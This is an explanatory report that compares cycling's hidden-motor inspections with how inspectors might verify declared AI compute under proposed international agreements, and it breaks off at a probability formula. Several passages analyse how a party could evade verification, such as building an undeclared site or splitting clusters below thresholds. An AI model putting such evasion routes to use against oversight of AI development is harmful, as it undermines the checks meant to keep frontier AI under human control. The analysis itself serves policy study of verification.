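# Searching for hidden hardware: bicycle motor inspections as a model for finding undeclared AI compute

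## Hidden motors and undeclared AI chips: the two problems

The Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), cycling's world governing body, uses the term "technological fraud" for racing on a bicycle with a hidden motor or bringing one to a race. Journalists usually call it motor doping or mechanical doping. UCI officials began looking for hidden motors in 2010, and at the 2025 Tour de France they checked up to 60 bicycles a day, according to Daily Maverick (2025). Their best-known find came in 2016, when a scan of a spare bicycle belonging to the Belgian cyclo-cross rider Femke Van den Driessche led them to a motor and a battery.

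Governments may one day have to search for hidden AI processors. The most powerful AI systems need thousands of specialised processors, and researchers have proposed agreements under which states or companies would report where those processors are and what they do. A party could break such an agreement by leaving some of them out of its report. Undeclared compute means processors, or uses of them, that a party must report under an agreement but has not.

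### Where a motor fits in a racing bicycle

The UCI requires a bicycle to be "propelled solely, through a chainset, by the legs", as road.cc reported in 2016. The best-documented way to break this rule is to put a motor in the seat tube, which runs from the saddle down to the pedals. In the Vivax Assist, an Austrian product for recreational riders, the motor slides down inside the tube and a bevel gear turns the axle that joins the two pedal cranks. The motor's power then reaches the rear wheel through the chain, as the rider's does. The battery sits in a water bottle or a saddle bag, and the rider starts the motor with a small button on the handlebars.

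Reports differ on how much power such a motor adds. road.cc put it at 200 watts at the rear wheel. In DW's *'Mechanical doping' in pro cycling?* (2016), Alessandro Bartoli, who fitted Vivax motors at a shop in Tuscany, said he set the motor at 250 watts, of which 120 to 140 reached the wheel. The lower figure is safer, because Bartoli was selling the product and had no reason to understate its power. It is still about half of the 250 watts that Deccan Herald said a professional might average over a four-hour race. But the motor whirs, fits only frames with a wide seat tube, and adds weight. A Vivax road bicycle on show a few years earlier weighed 10 kg, against the UCI's minimum of 6.8 kg. A battery in a bottle runs for 60 to 90 minutes, and Bartoli got about three hours by building one into the frame, so in a long road race a cheat would have to save the motor for the most important moments.

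A smaller motor can sit in the hub of the rear wheel. Much of what the public knows about such motors comes from Istvan (or Stefano) Varjas, a Hungarian engineer who builds hidden motors to order. He told reporters in 2016 that his hub motors produced about 25 watts and worked only for riders who could keep up a high pedalling rate, according to Deccan Herald.

The most elaborate design turns the wheel into part of the motor. The builder sets permanent magnets in the rim and hides coils of wire in the frame beside it. A current through a coil creates a magnetic field, and a controller times the current so that the field pulls each magnet as it approaches and pushes it as it leaves. The coils drive the wheel without touching it, so the motor has no gears to make a whining noise.

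For years the electromagnetic wheel was mostly rumour. In 2016 the Italian newspaper Gazzetta dello Sport claimed that riders could buy such wheels for €200,000 and gain 20 to 60 watts, but road.cc's *Are cyclists using €200,000 electromagnetic rear wheels* pointed out that the newspaper had barely explained how they worked. Varjas showed journalists a carbon rim with slots for magnets and said it gave 60 watts, according to Cyclingnews' *Mechanical doping used in Strade Bianche and Coppi e Bartali, claims investigation*. Lightweight, a wheel-maker, then openly built a drive of this kind into a carbon frame, as Cycling Weekly's *This electromagnetic 'hidden motor' bike can go 100kph* described. In February 2026, Global Cycling Network's video *Motor Doping IS Possible. We've Done It* showed a racing bicycle that recent engineering graduates had fitted with magnets and coils. Hackaday's *The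 Perfect Cheat's Racing Bicycle* reported that it gained just under 20 watts. The design therefore works at the bottom of the claimed range, but the only evidence for 60 watts is the word of Varjas, who sells the wheels.

### Why twenty watts is enough

According to Cyclingnews' *A €600K X-ray, an ex-Homeland Security investigator, and a murky underworld*, a motor in a professional's bicycle today would probably provide between 20 and 50 watts, which is enough for a winning attack but too little to make the rider's performance look absurd. Fairley reported in *Roping the Motor Dopers* that cycling experts thought 20 or 30 watts could decide a race.

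A rough calculation supports them. On a flat road most of a rider's effort goes into pushing air aside, and the power this takes rises with roughly the cube of speed, so a rider who produces 4 per cent more power goes only about 1.3 per cent faster. That agrees with the worked example in Cycling Weekly's *There are a lot of ways of using a wind tunnel*, where 10 extra watts save a 75 kg rider at 250 watts about 48 seconds an hour. By the same cube rule, 25 extra watts would save a little under two minutes an hour.

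The gain is larger on a steep climb, where most of the effort goes into lifting weight and speed rises almost in proportion to power. An extra 25 watts would save a rider producing 450 watts up to two minutes on a 40-minute climb. The Conversation compared a 74 kg rider at 450 watts, or 6.08 watts per kilogram, with a rider 5 kg lighter at the same power, or 6.52 watts per kilogram, and judged that the difference could decide who stays with the leaders. A hidden motor could supply the 33 or so watts that the heavier rider would need to match the lighter rider's ratio.

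A search designed to find the 1.8 kg systems sold to amateurs would look for something bulky and noisy, but a professional has good reason to use the smallest device that works.

### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI chip is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual example. A cluster is a large number of these chips networked so they can work on one task, and an AI data centre is the building or group of buildings that houses one or more clusters. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, counts buildings as one data centre if they share an owner or operator and are close together, usually less than 10 km apart.

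Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the peak performance of one H100. The leading data centres of mid-2024 had a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI expected Colossus 2, a site belonging to Elon Musk's xAI, to reach 1.4 million in 2026. Epoch AI found that the record capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

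The other common measure of a site is its electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle first. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego uses on average.

Chip counts and megawatts measure what a site could do. The size of a training run, the long computation that produces a model, is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. This can be estimated by multiplying the number of chips, the peak operations per second of each chip, the length of the run in seconds, and the share of the peak that the chips achieve in practice. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If 5,000 of them run for 90 days at 40 per cent of their peak, the total is about 1.6 × 10^25 operations.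 Half as many chips would reach the same total in twice the time, so a limit on operations does not by itself determine how big a cluster should concern an inspector.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call AI activity "large-scale" when it uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, so the run of 5,000 chips would just qualify. It would use a tiny share of the world's AI chips, which by January 2026 totaled more than 15 million H100-equivalents and needed more than 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. At that rate, about 670 watts per H100-equivalent, a cluster of 5,000 would draw between 3 and 4 megawatts, about a three-hundredth of New Carlisle's power, or more with older chips. Baker and colleagues say a practical agreement might set its threshold much higher,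 at hundreds of thousands of chips, since the leading developers were already near that scale in early 2025.

### Why anyone would have to declare a cluster

The case for declarations starts with two rival states that might both prefer that nobody deploys a powerful model before testing whether it helps people build weapons of mass destruction. A state that holds back alone may fall behind and still face the danger from the other side's models. Baker and colleagues argue that such states may refuse any rules unless they can check that others follow them. The rules they have in mind include compulsory tests, public disclosure of the largest models, and a halt to work on a model while its risks are unmanageable.

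Although the rules are about models, inspectors would count chips, mainly because chips are hard to copy and hard to hide. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, notes that leading AI work requires large amounts of computing, that the hardware takes up space and power, and that one company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips. Data and algorithms take up almost no room. Electricity is easy to measure, but factories and cities use it too, so an inspector who tried to account for all of it would have to pry into much that has nothing to do with AI.

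Counting chips does little about a dangerous model that someone runs on a small scale. Baker and colleagues also concede that violations will become easier as chips get faster and algorithms need fewer of them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warned that a developer can also rent computing capacity in a country outside the agreement.

As of December 2026, no binding international agreement appears to require states or companies to declare large AI clusters. In mid-2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board described, as an idea under discussion, a system in which developers would notify their government or an international body before a large training run, and the companies that rent out computing power would check the notice before granting access. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) likewise described states as considering agreements. The European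 Union, the United States and China had by then introduced laws or initiatives under which developers report on what their systems can do, but such reports do not list the chips an inspector would need to check. AI inspectors therefore have no equivalent of the UCI's rulebook for now, and any account of their inspections concerns a regime that states have yet to build.

### Where undeclared compute could be

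Baker and colleagues imagine a "Prover", the company or state that must show it has kept the rules, and a "Verifier" who checks. The Prover declares which large clusters it owns and what it uses them for. The Verifier then has two jobs. The first is to check that the Prover has described these uses truthfully and that they obey the rules. The second, which resembles a search for hidden motors, is to check that the Prover has left nothing out.

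A Prover can run secret work on chips it has declared, and it can also own a cluster it has not declared. Baker and colleagues further divide undeclared clusters into those hidden inside a data centre the Verifier already knows about and those that stand alone somewhere else. They drew on nuclear arms control and adapted their framework from one that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses. The comparison with cycling in the table below is this report's own.

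| What the Prover leaves out | Closest case in cycling | What the inspector starts with |
|---|---|---|
| Secret work on declared chips | No close match | The chips, but not a record of what they computed |
| Undeclared chips inside a declared site | A motor inside a bicycle that the team presents for scanning | A known building and a declared number of chips |
| A site that nobody has declared | A bicycle that the team never presents | A whole territory to search |

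Secret work on declared chips has no close match in cycling, because cycling's rule is about equipment. A hidden motor breaks the rule even if the rider never switches it on or never rides the bicycle. A chip is an ordinary commercial product that can do both permitted and forbidden work, and no scan of the hardware will show which it did.

Hidden chips in a declared building are a closer match for the motor in a scanned bicycle, because in both cases the inspector has the right object in front of him and has to find out what is inside. No legal racing bicycle contains a drive motor, so finding one proves a violation. But a declared data centre is full of AI chips, and the undeclared ones may be identical to the declared ones, so the inspector has to count the chips and compare the total with the declaration. The hidden chips can also be a much smaller addition. A 25-watt motor adds 10% to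 the output of a rider producing 250 watts, whereas 5,000 extra chips in a site the size of Colossus 2 would add less than 0.5%.

Cycling officials worry that a bicycle with a motor may never reach the scanner. Cyclingnews reported that David Lappartient, the UCI's president, complained that officials could not be sure the bicycle they tested after a stage was the one the rider had used, since riders change bicycles during a race and the spare travels on the roof of a team car. Even so, the UCI's search is limited, because a motor is useful only if the bicycle appears on the road, on a known day and usually in front of cameras. An undeclared data centre never has to appear in public, and its owner can choose the site to evade inspectors.

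Baker and colleagues conclude that a system of checks is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will pick whichever route looks safest. Suppose inspectors would catch hidden chips at a declared site nine times in ten, but a hidden site only three times in ten. A well-informed violator would build the hidden site, and the chance of catching it would be 30 per cent, however good the inspections at declared sites. This rule of thumb fails if the violator splits the chips between a declared site and a hidden one, so that each part is too small to count as large-scale. For that case, Baker and colleagues suggest setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole.

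## How a racing bicycle is checked for a motor

Officials can inspect a bicycle in the Tour de France three times in one day. An official may scan it at the team bus before the stage, other officials watch it on the road, and after the finish they may X-ray it and take it apart. The UCI (2025) described this sequence in its announcement for the 2025 Tour and appears to have published no comparable description for 2026. Its earlier announcements describe the same order and add some details.

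### The scan at the team bus

Before each of the 21 stages, a technical commissaire, the UCI official responsible for equipment, goes round the team buses with a magnetic tablet. L'Équipe's *Dopage technologique : L'UCI défend l'efficacité de ses tablettes* (2017), which reported on a French television investigation, describes the device as an ordinary iPad with an added magnet and an app. Cycling Weekly's *UCI testing could be missing hidden motors in bikes, report suggests* explains that the tablet detects changes in magnetic flux density, the strength of the magnetic field at a given point.

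The added magnet surrounds the tablet with a steady field. Carbon fibre hardly disturbs that field, so an empty carbon tube gives an even reading along its length. Iron and steel concentrate the field, and a motor contains steel and usually strong permanent magnets with fields of their own. When the commissaire moves the tablet past such a part, the reading on the screen changes. According to L'Équipe, the UCI has called the method magnetic resonance, but the name is misleading. A hospital's magnetic resonance scanner uses a very strong magnet and radio pulses to make atomic nuclei give off signals, which an iPad with a small magnet cannot do.

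The tablet responds to any iron or magnet, and a legal bicycle has steel screws and bearings, and often a battery and small motors for its electronic gears. Cyclingnews reported in *Doubts raised over effectiveness of UCI tests for mechanical doping* that the Fraunhofer Institute for Nondestructive Testing in Germany tried the tablet on a bicycle with a motor and got a signal at the motor and at three places without one. The commissaire therefore has to know where a legal bicycle produces signals and notice any signal elsewhere.

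An official has to hold the tablet close to the frame because the magnetic signal weakens quickly with distance. A small magnet's field weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so at twice the distance it is an eighth as strong. With a steel part that has no magnetism of its own, the tablet's field weakens on its way to the part and the part's response weakens on its way back, so at twice the distance the signal is about a sixty-fourth as strong. The cube rule holds well only when the distance is much larger than the parts themselves. A slow pass also helps, because a fast one leaves the sensor beside the motor for only a moment.

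The UCI planned a better tablet. Its *Fight against technological fraud* (2018), a slide presentation for the press, proposed a cheap handheld device with several magnetometers, which are sensors that measure magnetic fields. A single sensor gives one reading at a time, but several side by side can produce a picture of the field, which makes it easier to tell a motor from a bolt. The UCI (2019) hoped to have the first of these devices in use in 2020. In 2022 it reported only a recent software upgrade to the tablets it had introduced in 2016, so it is unclear whether the new devices were ever used.

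It is also unclear how many bicycles the tablets cover. The UCI said before the 2022 Tour that its commissaire would check every bicycle used at the start of a stage, and the UCI (2024) repeated this two years later. But the UCI (2023) counted 837 tablet checks over the 21 stages of the 2023 Tour, or about 40 a stage, and 176 riders started that race. Cyclingnews likewise put the daily number at 30 to 40 bicycles in the biggest races. Unless the UCI records several bicycles as a single check, the morning scan covers about a quarter of the field. Someone designing a similar inspection should assume about the same coverage, and should ask how many objects inspectors scanned before accepting a claim that they scanned them all.

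### Watching for bicycle changes

The morning scan and the X-ray both miss a bicycle that a rider uses only in the middle of a stage, which is the gap Lappartient complained about. To address this gap, the UCI has a Video Commissaire follow the race on screen and look for incidents that might justify a closer check. The commissaires who travel with the riders do the same from the road. According to a Reuters report in China Daily (2025), officials now monitor bicycle changes in real time.

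In 2022 the UCI gave "an abnormally high number of bike changes" as a reason for suspicion. In that case officials could also check the spare bicycles on the team car. By 2025 the monitoring covered riders' performance as well as incidents, though the UCI did not explain what performance would count as suspicious.

A change of bicycle is weak evidence by itself, because riders have many innocent reasons for one. Cyclingnews noted that changes have become more common since professionals adopted disc brakes, which make it slower to replace a wheel after a puncture, so riders now often take another bicycle instead. Lappartient told a podcast that he had seen videos of riders changing bicycles 10 km from the finish for no obvious reason, though he admitted that they might have had real reasons. The Video Commissaire can therefore use a change to pick out a bicycle for inspection, but not to show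 that anyone cheated. Television coverage also concentrates on the front of the race, so a change far behind the leaders may go unseen.

### Choosing bicycles at the finish

After the stage, officials choose a small number of bicycles for a stronger test. The UCI's rules for the 2022, 2024 and 2025 Tours sort them in the same way:

- Officials always take the bicycles of the stage winner and of the riders in the four leaders' jerseys: yellow for the overall lead, green for points, polka dot for the mountains and white for the best young rider.
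- They draw several more riders at random. The UCI set the number at three or four in 2022 and has since said only "several".
- They add any rider who has aroused suspicion, for example through an odd reading at the bus or something the Video Commissaire noticed.

The automatic checks cover the riders with the most to gain from a motor that day. Any other rider can be picked in the random draw, including team-mates who shelter their leader from the wind and might use a motor without ever winning. At the 2023 Tour, officials checked six randomly chosen riders who had also been drug-tested, according to Hallam-Gravells in *UCI conducts 997 tests for hidden motors at Tour de France*.

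Officials at the 2022 race can rarely have chosen a bicycle for X-ray because something about it looked wrong. The UCI's *Fight against technological fraud* (2022) reports 119 X-ray checks over the first 15 stages, or about eight a stage. The stage winner, four jersey wearers and three or four random riders already account for eight or nine checks, or slightly fewer when the winner also wears a jersey.

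Nick Raudenski, a former US Homeland Security investigator who took over the UCI's motor programme in May 2024, wanted the checks to follow a strategy. He told Reuters that checking bicycles without one was like "throwing your hook out in the middle of a lake", as Daily Maverick reported. That year the UCI began to offer rewards for usable information about hidden motors. The number of X-ray checks at the Tour also rose to 192, or about nine a stage. If the number of automatic and random selections stayed the same, the increase left room to check perhaps one more bicycle a day.

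Once a rider on the list crosses the line, officials tag the bicycle and start the check within minutes. This makes it hard for a team to swap the bicycle between the finish and the X-ray, but it doesn't address a swap made earlier on the road.

### Two kinds of X-ray

The UCI introduced its first X-ray machine for bicycles in 2018. It is a lead-lined cabinet from VJ Technologies, which makes inspection equipment for industries such as aerospace and nuclear power. An operator fixes the bicycle to a sliding mount outside the cabinet, pushes it in by hand and closes the door. The machine then produces an image of the complete bicycle in five minutes.

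The cabinet uses transmission X-rays. An X-ray tube on one side sends a beam through the bicycle, and a flat digital detector on the other side records the rays that get through. The share that passes through a material is e^(−μx), where x is the thickness and μ measures how strongly the material blocks the rays. At a medium X-ray energy of 60 kiloelectronvolts, μ is about 0.28 per centimetre for carbon fibre and about 14 for copper. Roughly 95 per cent of the rays pass through both one-millimetre walls of a carbon frame tube, while a millimetre of copper blocks about three-quarters of them. In the image, the frame tube looks almost transparent, and the copper windings of a motor inside it appear as a dark shape. The UCI showed reporters two such pictures, one of a normal bicycle and one of a bicycle with a motor.

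In a transmission picture, parts that lie one behind the other merge into a single shadow. A motor in the open length of a carbon tube is easier to see because few other parts overlap it. A legal bicycle already has a lot of metal around the pedal axle and inside the wheel hubs, so to find a motor there, the inspector has to know what the normal shadow looks like or take a second picture from another angle.

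In 2021 the UCI added a portable device that can also work by backscatter. *L'UCI présente sa nouvelle arme contre le dopage technologique* (Boulenger, 2021) describes a demonstration in which Michael Rogers, the UCI's innovation manager, scanned one normal bicycle and one with a motor. The device weighs 3.5 kg and costs €45,000. Lappartient put the price of the previous equipment, a cabinet, at nearly €500,000, and Cyclingnews has since put it at €600,000. Even at the lower figure, the UCI could buy 11 portable devices for the price of one cabinet.

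A backscatter device makes an image from X-rays that strike electrons in a material and scatter back towards the source. Light materials such as carbon and plastic return many of these rays and look bright, while metals such as steel and copper absorb most of them and look dark. Because the source and the detector are on the same side, an official can hold the device against a bicycle that is leaning on a wall, with no cabinet around it. The image gets weaker with depth because the rays have to travel in and back out. This hardly matters in a thin-walled carbon tube a few centimetres wide, but it matters more where thick metal surrounds the space being inspected. For such places, the UCI's device can also make transmission images, which require a detector on the far side of the part.

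Rogers explained that the device has two levels of scan. If the first shows something abnormal, the operator can switch to the second, which has a higher resolution. The pictures appear at once, and officials at the race can send them to specialists elsewhere in the UCI, who examine them immediately and keep them on file. If the UCI later discovers a new way of hiding a motor, its specialists can check the old pictures for it.

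The cabinet covers the whole bicycle, while the portable device covers only the section in front of it. An official has to decide where to point the portable device and will miss a motor in a place nobody thought to examine. But the UCI can send the portable device to far more races. Lappartient said at the presentation that the aim was to put doubt in the minds of cheats, not to check every race in every category.

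### Taking a bicycle apart

If an X-ray image is inconclusive, officials can dismantle the bicycle. Raudenski described a "partial dismantlement" in which they open only the components they want to see, because the bicycle looks suspicious or someone has given them information.

Between X-raying a bicycle and taking it apart, technicians can also put a camera inside the frame. Cyclingnews reported that Raudenski showed the teams a video of this being done to Jonas Vingegaard's bicycle at the Tour, during a seminar in late 2024. The camera may be the "new non-intrusive inspection tool" that the UCI had announced before that race without naming it. The UCI promised more information after the 2024 Tour, but in its plan for 2025 it named only magnetic tablets, X-rays and "other inspection techniques". So no tool introduced since 2024 has a public description detailed enough for an outsider to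 judge how well it works.

Officials need to see the motor itself because a finding carries serious penalties. Under the rules the UCI presented in 2018, a guilty rider faces disqualification, a suspension of at least six months and a fine of 20,000 to 200,000 Swiss francs. The team can be fined up to 1 million francs. An odd magnetic reading would be weak evidence for such penalties because a steel bolt can also produce one, whereas a motor is much harder to dispute.

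### Why the weaker test comes first

X-rays show far more than the tablet does, but X-raying every bicycle would take too long. At five minutes each, 176 bicycles would keep one cabinet busy for more than 14 hours, while eight would take 40 minutes. One official can carry the tablet from bus to bus and scan many bicycles before the start.

| Step | What it costs | What it covers at the Tour |
|---|---|---|
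| Magnetic tablet | A short scan by one official | About 40 bicycles a stage in 2023 |
| Video monitoring | An official's attention, with no delay for riders | Any rider, but only while someone can see the bicycle |
| X-ray | Five minutes for a whole bicycle in the cabinet | About eight bicycles a stage in 2022 |
| Dismantling | A mechanic's work, with the bicycle out of use | Bicycles that still raise a question after the other checks |

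A quick first test can raise some false alarms if a second test can settle them easily. When a bolt or a gear battery disturbs the tablet's reading, officials can X-ray the bicycle that evening without taking it apart, so they can follow up even small oddities. The tablet is a weak test, however, so a clean reading proves little and is not a good reason to leave a bicycle alone.

For the same reason, the UCI X-rays the winner's bicycle whether or not the tablet has flagged it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the tablet detects a hidden motor half the time and the X-ray detects it 95 per cent of the time. If officials X-rayed only flagged bicycles, they would catch a winner with a motor about 48 per cent of the time, even if they scanned every bicycle with the tablet. X-raying the winner's bicycle regardless raises the chance to at least 95 per cent, provided that the winner finished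 on the bicycle with the motor.

An ordinary rider with a hidden motor is much less likely to be caught. With 40 scans among 176 bicycles, the chance that the tablet reaches the rider's bicycle and finds the motor is about 11 per cent. The random draw at the finish adds about 2 points, for a total of about 13 per cent on one stage. This assumes that officials choose bicycles for the morning scan at random, which the UCI has not stated. The sequence of checks is strong mainly where it guarantees an X-ray, and a team that knows the selection rules can work out which of its riders is least likely to face one.

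### The tracker and the tags

In 2018 the UCI announced two projects that might have allowed it to check for motors between the morning scan and the finish. The first was a tracker on every bicycle that would detect a running motor at any point in the race. The UCI developed it with CEA Tech, the technology branch of the French atomic energy commission.

An electric motor leaks some of its magnetic field when it runs. The tracker contained a magnetometer to detect this stray field and would have sent an alarm over the internet to a UCI commissaire. Digital Trends described the device as about the size of a smartphone. Unlike the tablet, it was designed to stay on the bicycle during riding, so it could have raised the alarm on a bicycle that the rider later exchanged and that never reached the X-ray. It would also have helped against Varjas's electromagnetic wheels if, as he told Cyclingnews,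 "Once the wheel stops, there is no proof." His claim is doubtful, since permanent magnets keep their field when a wheel stops, and an X-ray would still show the magnets and coils.

It was hard to distinguish a motor from other things that disturb a magnetic field during a race. Minatec's *Cycling* (2018) listed turning wheels and pedals, and passing cars and motorcycles, among the disturbances that the researchers still had to identify. Even a low rate of false alarms would have been a problem. With 176 riders on the road for about four hours on each of 21 days, the trackers would have recorded nearly 15,000 hours of riding. One false alarm per thousand hours would have meant about 15 during the Tour, and each could have led to a public accusation against an innocent rider.

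Several teams tried the tracker at the 2018 Tour. In 2019, the UCI reported that the trial had shown the method could detect a hidden motor while it was running, and said it was looking for a manufacturer. Cyclingnews' *UCI planning to step up mechanical doping measures from 2020* (2019) described the device as ready for production.

The tracker never entered regular use. Cyclingnews' *French inquiry into mechanical doping dropped for lack of evidence* and Cycling Weekly's *Case closed after no hidden motors found in peloton after two years*, both relying on L'Équipe, report that the UCI gave up the partnership in 2020 because of the cost. Cycling Weekly called the devices thermal scanners, but CEA Tech's own slides show magnetometers. The pandemic had cut the UCI's income, and at the end of June the UCI dismissed Jean-Christophe Péraud, the manager who had led the work. Cyclingnews' *UCI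 insists mechanical doping fight 'unchanged' despite Péraud's dismissal* quotes a UCI statement praising his part in the tracker project. The UCI's plans for the 2022, 2024 and 2025 Tours include no such device. The UCI considered the trial a technical success but published no error rates by which anyone else could judge it.

At the 2025 world championships in Rwanda, every rider carried a GPS unit under the saddle. The UCI (2025) introduced the units so that race control would notice, for instance, a rider who had suddenly stopped on the course. The units report position and speed and were not designed to find motors. In 2026 the UCI said it wanted such units in regular professional races even though the teams had not agreed on a joint proposal, according to Brújula Bike's *Every race and as quickly as possible*.

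The second project from 2018 was a tagging system. The UCI wanted to give every frame and wheel a unique number, which officials could scan before, during and after a race and compare with a database. Part of this system came into use at the 2023 Tour de France and the women's Tour. Teams had to submit a list of their equipment more than a month ahead (UCI, 2023), and UCI staff then attached a radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag to each frame. Removing the tag destroys it, so a team cannot move it to another frame. According to Cyclingnews' *UCI confirms Road Equipment Registration Procedure for Tour de France*, staff fitted the tags at the team hotels in the days before the race, and officials scanned them from time to time during the race.

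The UCI introduced the RFID tags mainly to check that equipment was safe, legal and on sale to the public. They can help in a search for motors because they let an official confirm that the team registered the frame being ridden. But a tag only identifies the frame, and a team could add a motor after registration without disturbing the tag. The 2018 plan had included tags on wheels, but the 2023 tags went only on frames, so a rider could still change to a wheel with a motor in the hub or magnets in the rim. The UCI did not mention the tags in its descriptions of the motor checks for 2024 and 2025, and it is not clear whether officials still use them to look for motors.

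## What years of clean bicycle checks prove

Published figures for eight editions of the Tour de France since 2016 add up to about 15,000 motor checks, none of which found a motor. The UCI (2016) reported 3,773 magnetic scans at that year's race, and the UCI (2017) reported more than 4,000 checks at the next. The UCI (2018) began to count X-rays separately when it introduced its X-ray cabinet. The UCI (2021) split its figures by tool only after 15 of the 21 stages, and did the same in 2022. The UCI (2023) published the fullest count, which covered the 2023 race. For 2025, Domestique's *Tour de France 2025* (2025) collected the race jury's daily bulletins, whose 21 figures add up to 1,071 bicycles checked.

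| Tour | Magnetic scans | X-rays | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3,773 | Some, number not given | – |
| 2017 | – | – | Over 4,000 |
| 2018 | 2,852 | 164 | 3,016, plus thermal images |
| 2021 | 606 after 15 stages | 114 after 15 stages | 1,008 |
| 2022 | 593 after 15 stages | 119 after 15 stages | 934 |
| 2023 | 837 | 160 | 997 |
| 2024 | – | 192 | – |
| 2025 | – | – | 1,071 |

The UCI does not appear to have published the numbers marked with a dash, or totals for 2019, 2020 or 2026.

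Officials made about 180 magnetic scans a stage in 2016, close to the whole field, but only about 40 in 2023. The number of X-rays has stayed between seven and ten a stage. The number of inspections also varies from day to day. In 2025 officials inspected 71 bicycles on the first stage but only 19 or 20 on stages 2, 5 and 13. Stage 13 was an uphill time trial, where riders climb alone against the clock and a few extra watts save the most time.

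### The motors that officials did find

The only confirmed case at the top level was in January 2016 at the cyclo-cross world championships in Heusden-Zolder, Belgium. Cyclo-cross riders race laps of a short, muddy course and keep spare bicycles in a pit beside it. Femke Van den Driessche, the 19-year-old Belgian under-23 champion, had mechanical trouble on the last lap of the women's under-23 race, according to Canadian Cycling Magazine's *Rider sanctioned six years by UCI for using a motor*. Officials scanned a bicycle in her pit area with the magnetic tablet and got a signal. The UCI (2016) reported that the seat tube held a Vivax motor and a battery, controlled by a Bluetooth switch under the handlebar tape. Officials scanned just over 100 bicycles at the event.

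Van den Driessche said the bicycle belonged to a friend and was in the pit by mistake. She then gave up cycling and decided not to fight the charge because, RoadCyclingUK reported, a defence would cost too much and she saw no chance of acquittal when the bicycle had been in her pit. In April the UCI's Disciplinary Commission fined her 20,000 Swiss francs, banned her for six years from 11 October 2015 and struck out her results since that date (UCI, 2016).

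The UCI credited the find to a scan and did not mention a tip, but Cyclingnews wrote in 2017 that the tablet had yet to uncover any cases. The UCI had an interest in crediting its new tool, but its account is more specific and dates from within three months of the race.

The French case began when a 43-year-old amateur surprised people with his sudden ability to climb at a race in Les Eyzies, in the Dordogne, according to Sud Ouest's *Un moteur découvert dans un vélo lors d'une course amateur* (2017). A week later, the local prosecutor, the French cycling federation and Christophe Bassons, a former professional working for the national anti-doping agency, ran a joint operation at another race nearby. They checked his bicycle at the finish, and he admitted using a motor. The gendarmes then questioned him about earlier races to work out how much prize money he had won with it. He received a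 five-year suspension and community service.

In Austria, an anonymous informant named the rider in advance of a race in St Johann in Tirol. He was a Hungarian in the 65 to 69 age group who had won by nearly two minutes the year before. The organiser, Harald Baumann, had already noticed him pacing nervously around the start. L'Équipe's *Un cas de dopage mécanique lors d'une course amateur autrichienne* (2018) reported that officials checked his bicycle with a phone app, and that when they confronted him, he switched off the motor and left without a word.

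road.cc reported on another amateur, a French pensioner caught in 2022. A thermal camera was used in the 2017 case of the Italian amateur Alessandro Andreoli.

In both the French and Austrian cases, someone suspected the rider before anyone examined the bicycle. These cases don't show that tips work better than scans, because amateur races had few scans. After the French case, Michel Callot, the federation's president, said that amateur cycling lacked the detection equipment used in the professional sport, and asked the UCI and the French government to supply some.

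### The wheel that the tablet missed

In 2017 the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera, the French television programme Stade 2 and the German broadcaster ARD got hold of one of the UCI's magnetic tablets and took it to the Fraunhofer Institute in Saarbrücken to find out how well it worked. Bernd Valeske, the institute's deputy director, first tried it on a bicycle with a simple motor in the seat tube, much like Van den Driessche's. The tablet detected the motor but also gave three false signals elsewhere on the frame.

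Valeske's team then scanned a bicycle with an electromagnetic wheel. The tablet registered nothing around the wheel, but an X-ray clearly showed metal plates and cables under the carbon. L'Équipe's *Dopage technologique* (2017) adds that in the television report the tablet also failed to detect a motor in a wheel hub. It could also miss a motor in the frame if the tester moved it too fast or held it too far away. Cyclingnews' *UCI's mechanical doping tests called into question* reported that Varjas took part in the programme and showed off his latest wheel. Varjas sells such wheels and gains if people think the UCI cannot find them, but the institute did the X-ray and the scan.

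The Italian reporter called the hidden parts "induction plates", which may explain why the tablet missed them. An induction motor needs no permanent magnets. Its coils create currents in copper or aluminium plates, and the magnetic fields of those currents turn the wheel. Neither metal is magnetic like iron, so the plates would hardly disturb the tablet's field while the motor is off. A wheel with permanent magnets in the rim should be much easier to detect.

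The UCI replied the next day that the people in the programme had not been trained to use the device. It cited a trial by Microbac, an American testing laboratory, in which trained staff found the hidden motor in every scan. It also said its operators learn to treat the tablet as a first check and to have a bicycle taken apart if they suspect anything.

Lack of training could explain why testers missed the motor in the frame, since the tester controls distance and speed, but it doesn't explain the missed wheel well. The same testers had just found the motor in the seat tube with the same tablet, and practice doesn't help if a device gives no signal. According to Cyclingnews, Microbac's result concerned a motor in the frame, and its data suggested that one in three of the tablet's detections was false. The two trials are therefore compatible, since a trained tester using the tablet may find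 nearly every motor of the Vivax type but no induction wheels.

Inspectors also have to follow up on suspicious readings. A mechanic with one of the top teams told Corriere della Sera that his bicycles had gone through more than 2,000 scans and that inspectors had never asked for a second test or opened a frame. Yet the tablet gives false signals often enough that some of those scans must have produced a reading worth following up. If inspectors learn to ignore such readings, they will sometimes ignore a real motor too. How much a clean record proves depends on the sensitivity of the whole procedure, from the scan to the opened frame, which may be well below the tablet's sensitivity in a laboratory.

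David Lappartient, then a candidate for the UCI presidency, promised X-rays, thermal cameras and more dismantling. He won the election that month, and the X-ray cabinet arrived the following season.

### What a run of clean results can rule out

Suppose that a share p of the tested bicycles hide a motor, and that a test detects a hidden motor with probability s, its sensitivity. One test then finds a motor with probability ps and comes back clean with probability 1 − ps. The chance that n independent tests all come back clean is

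(1 − ps)^n

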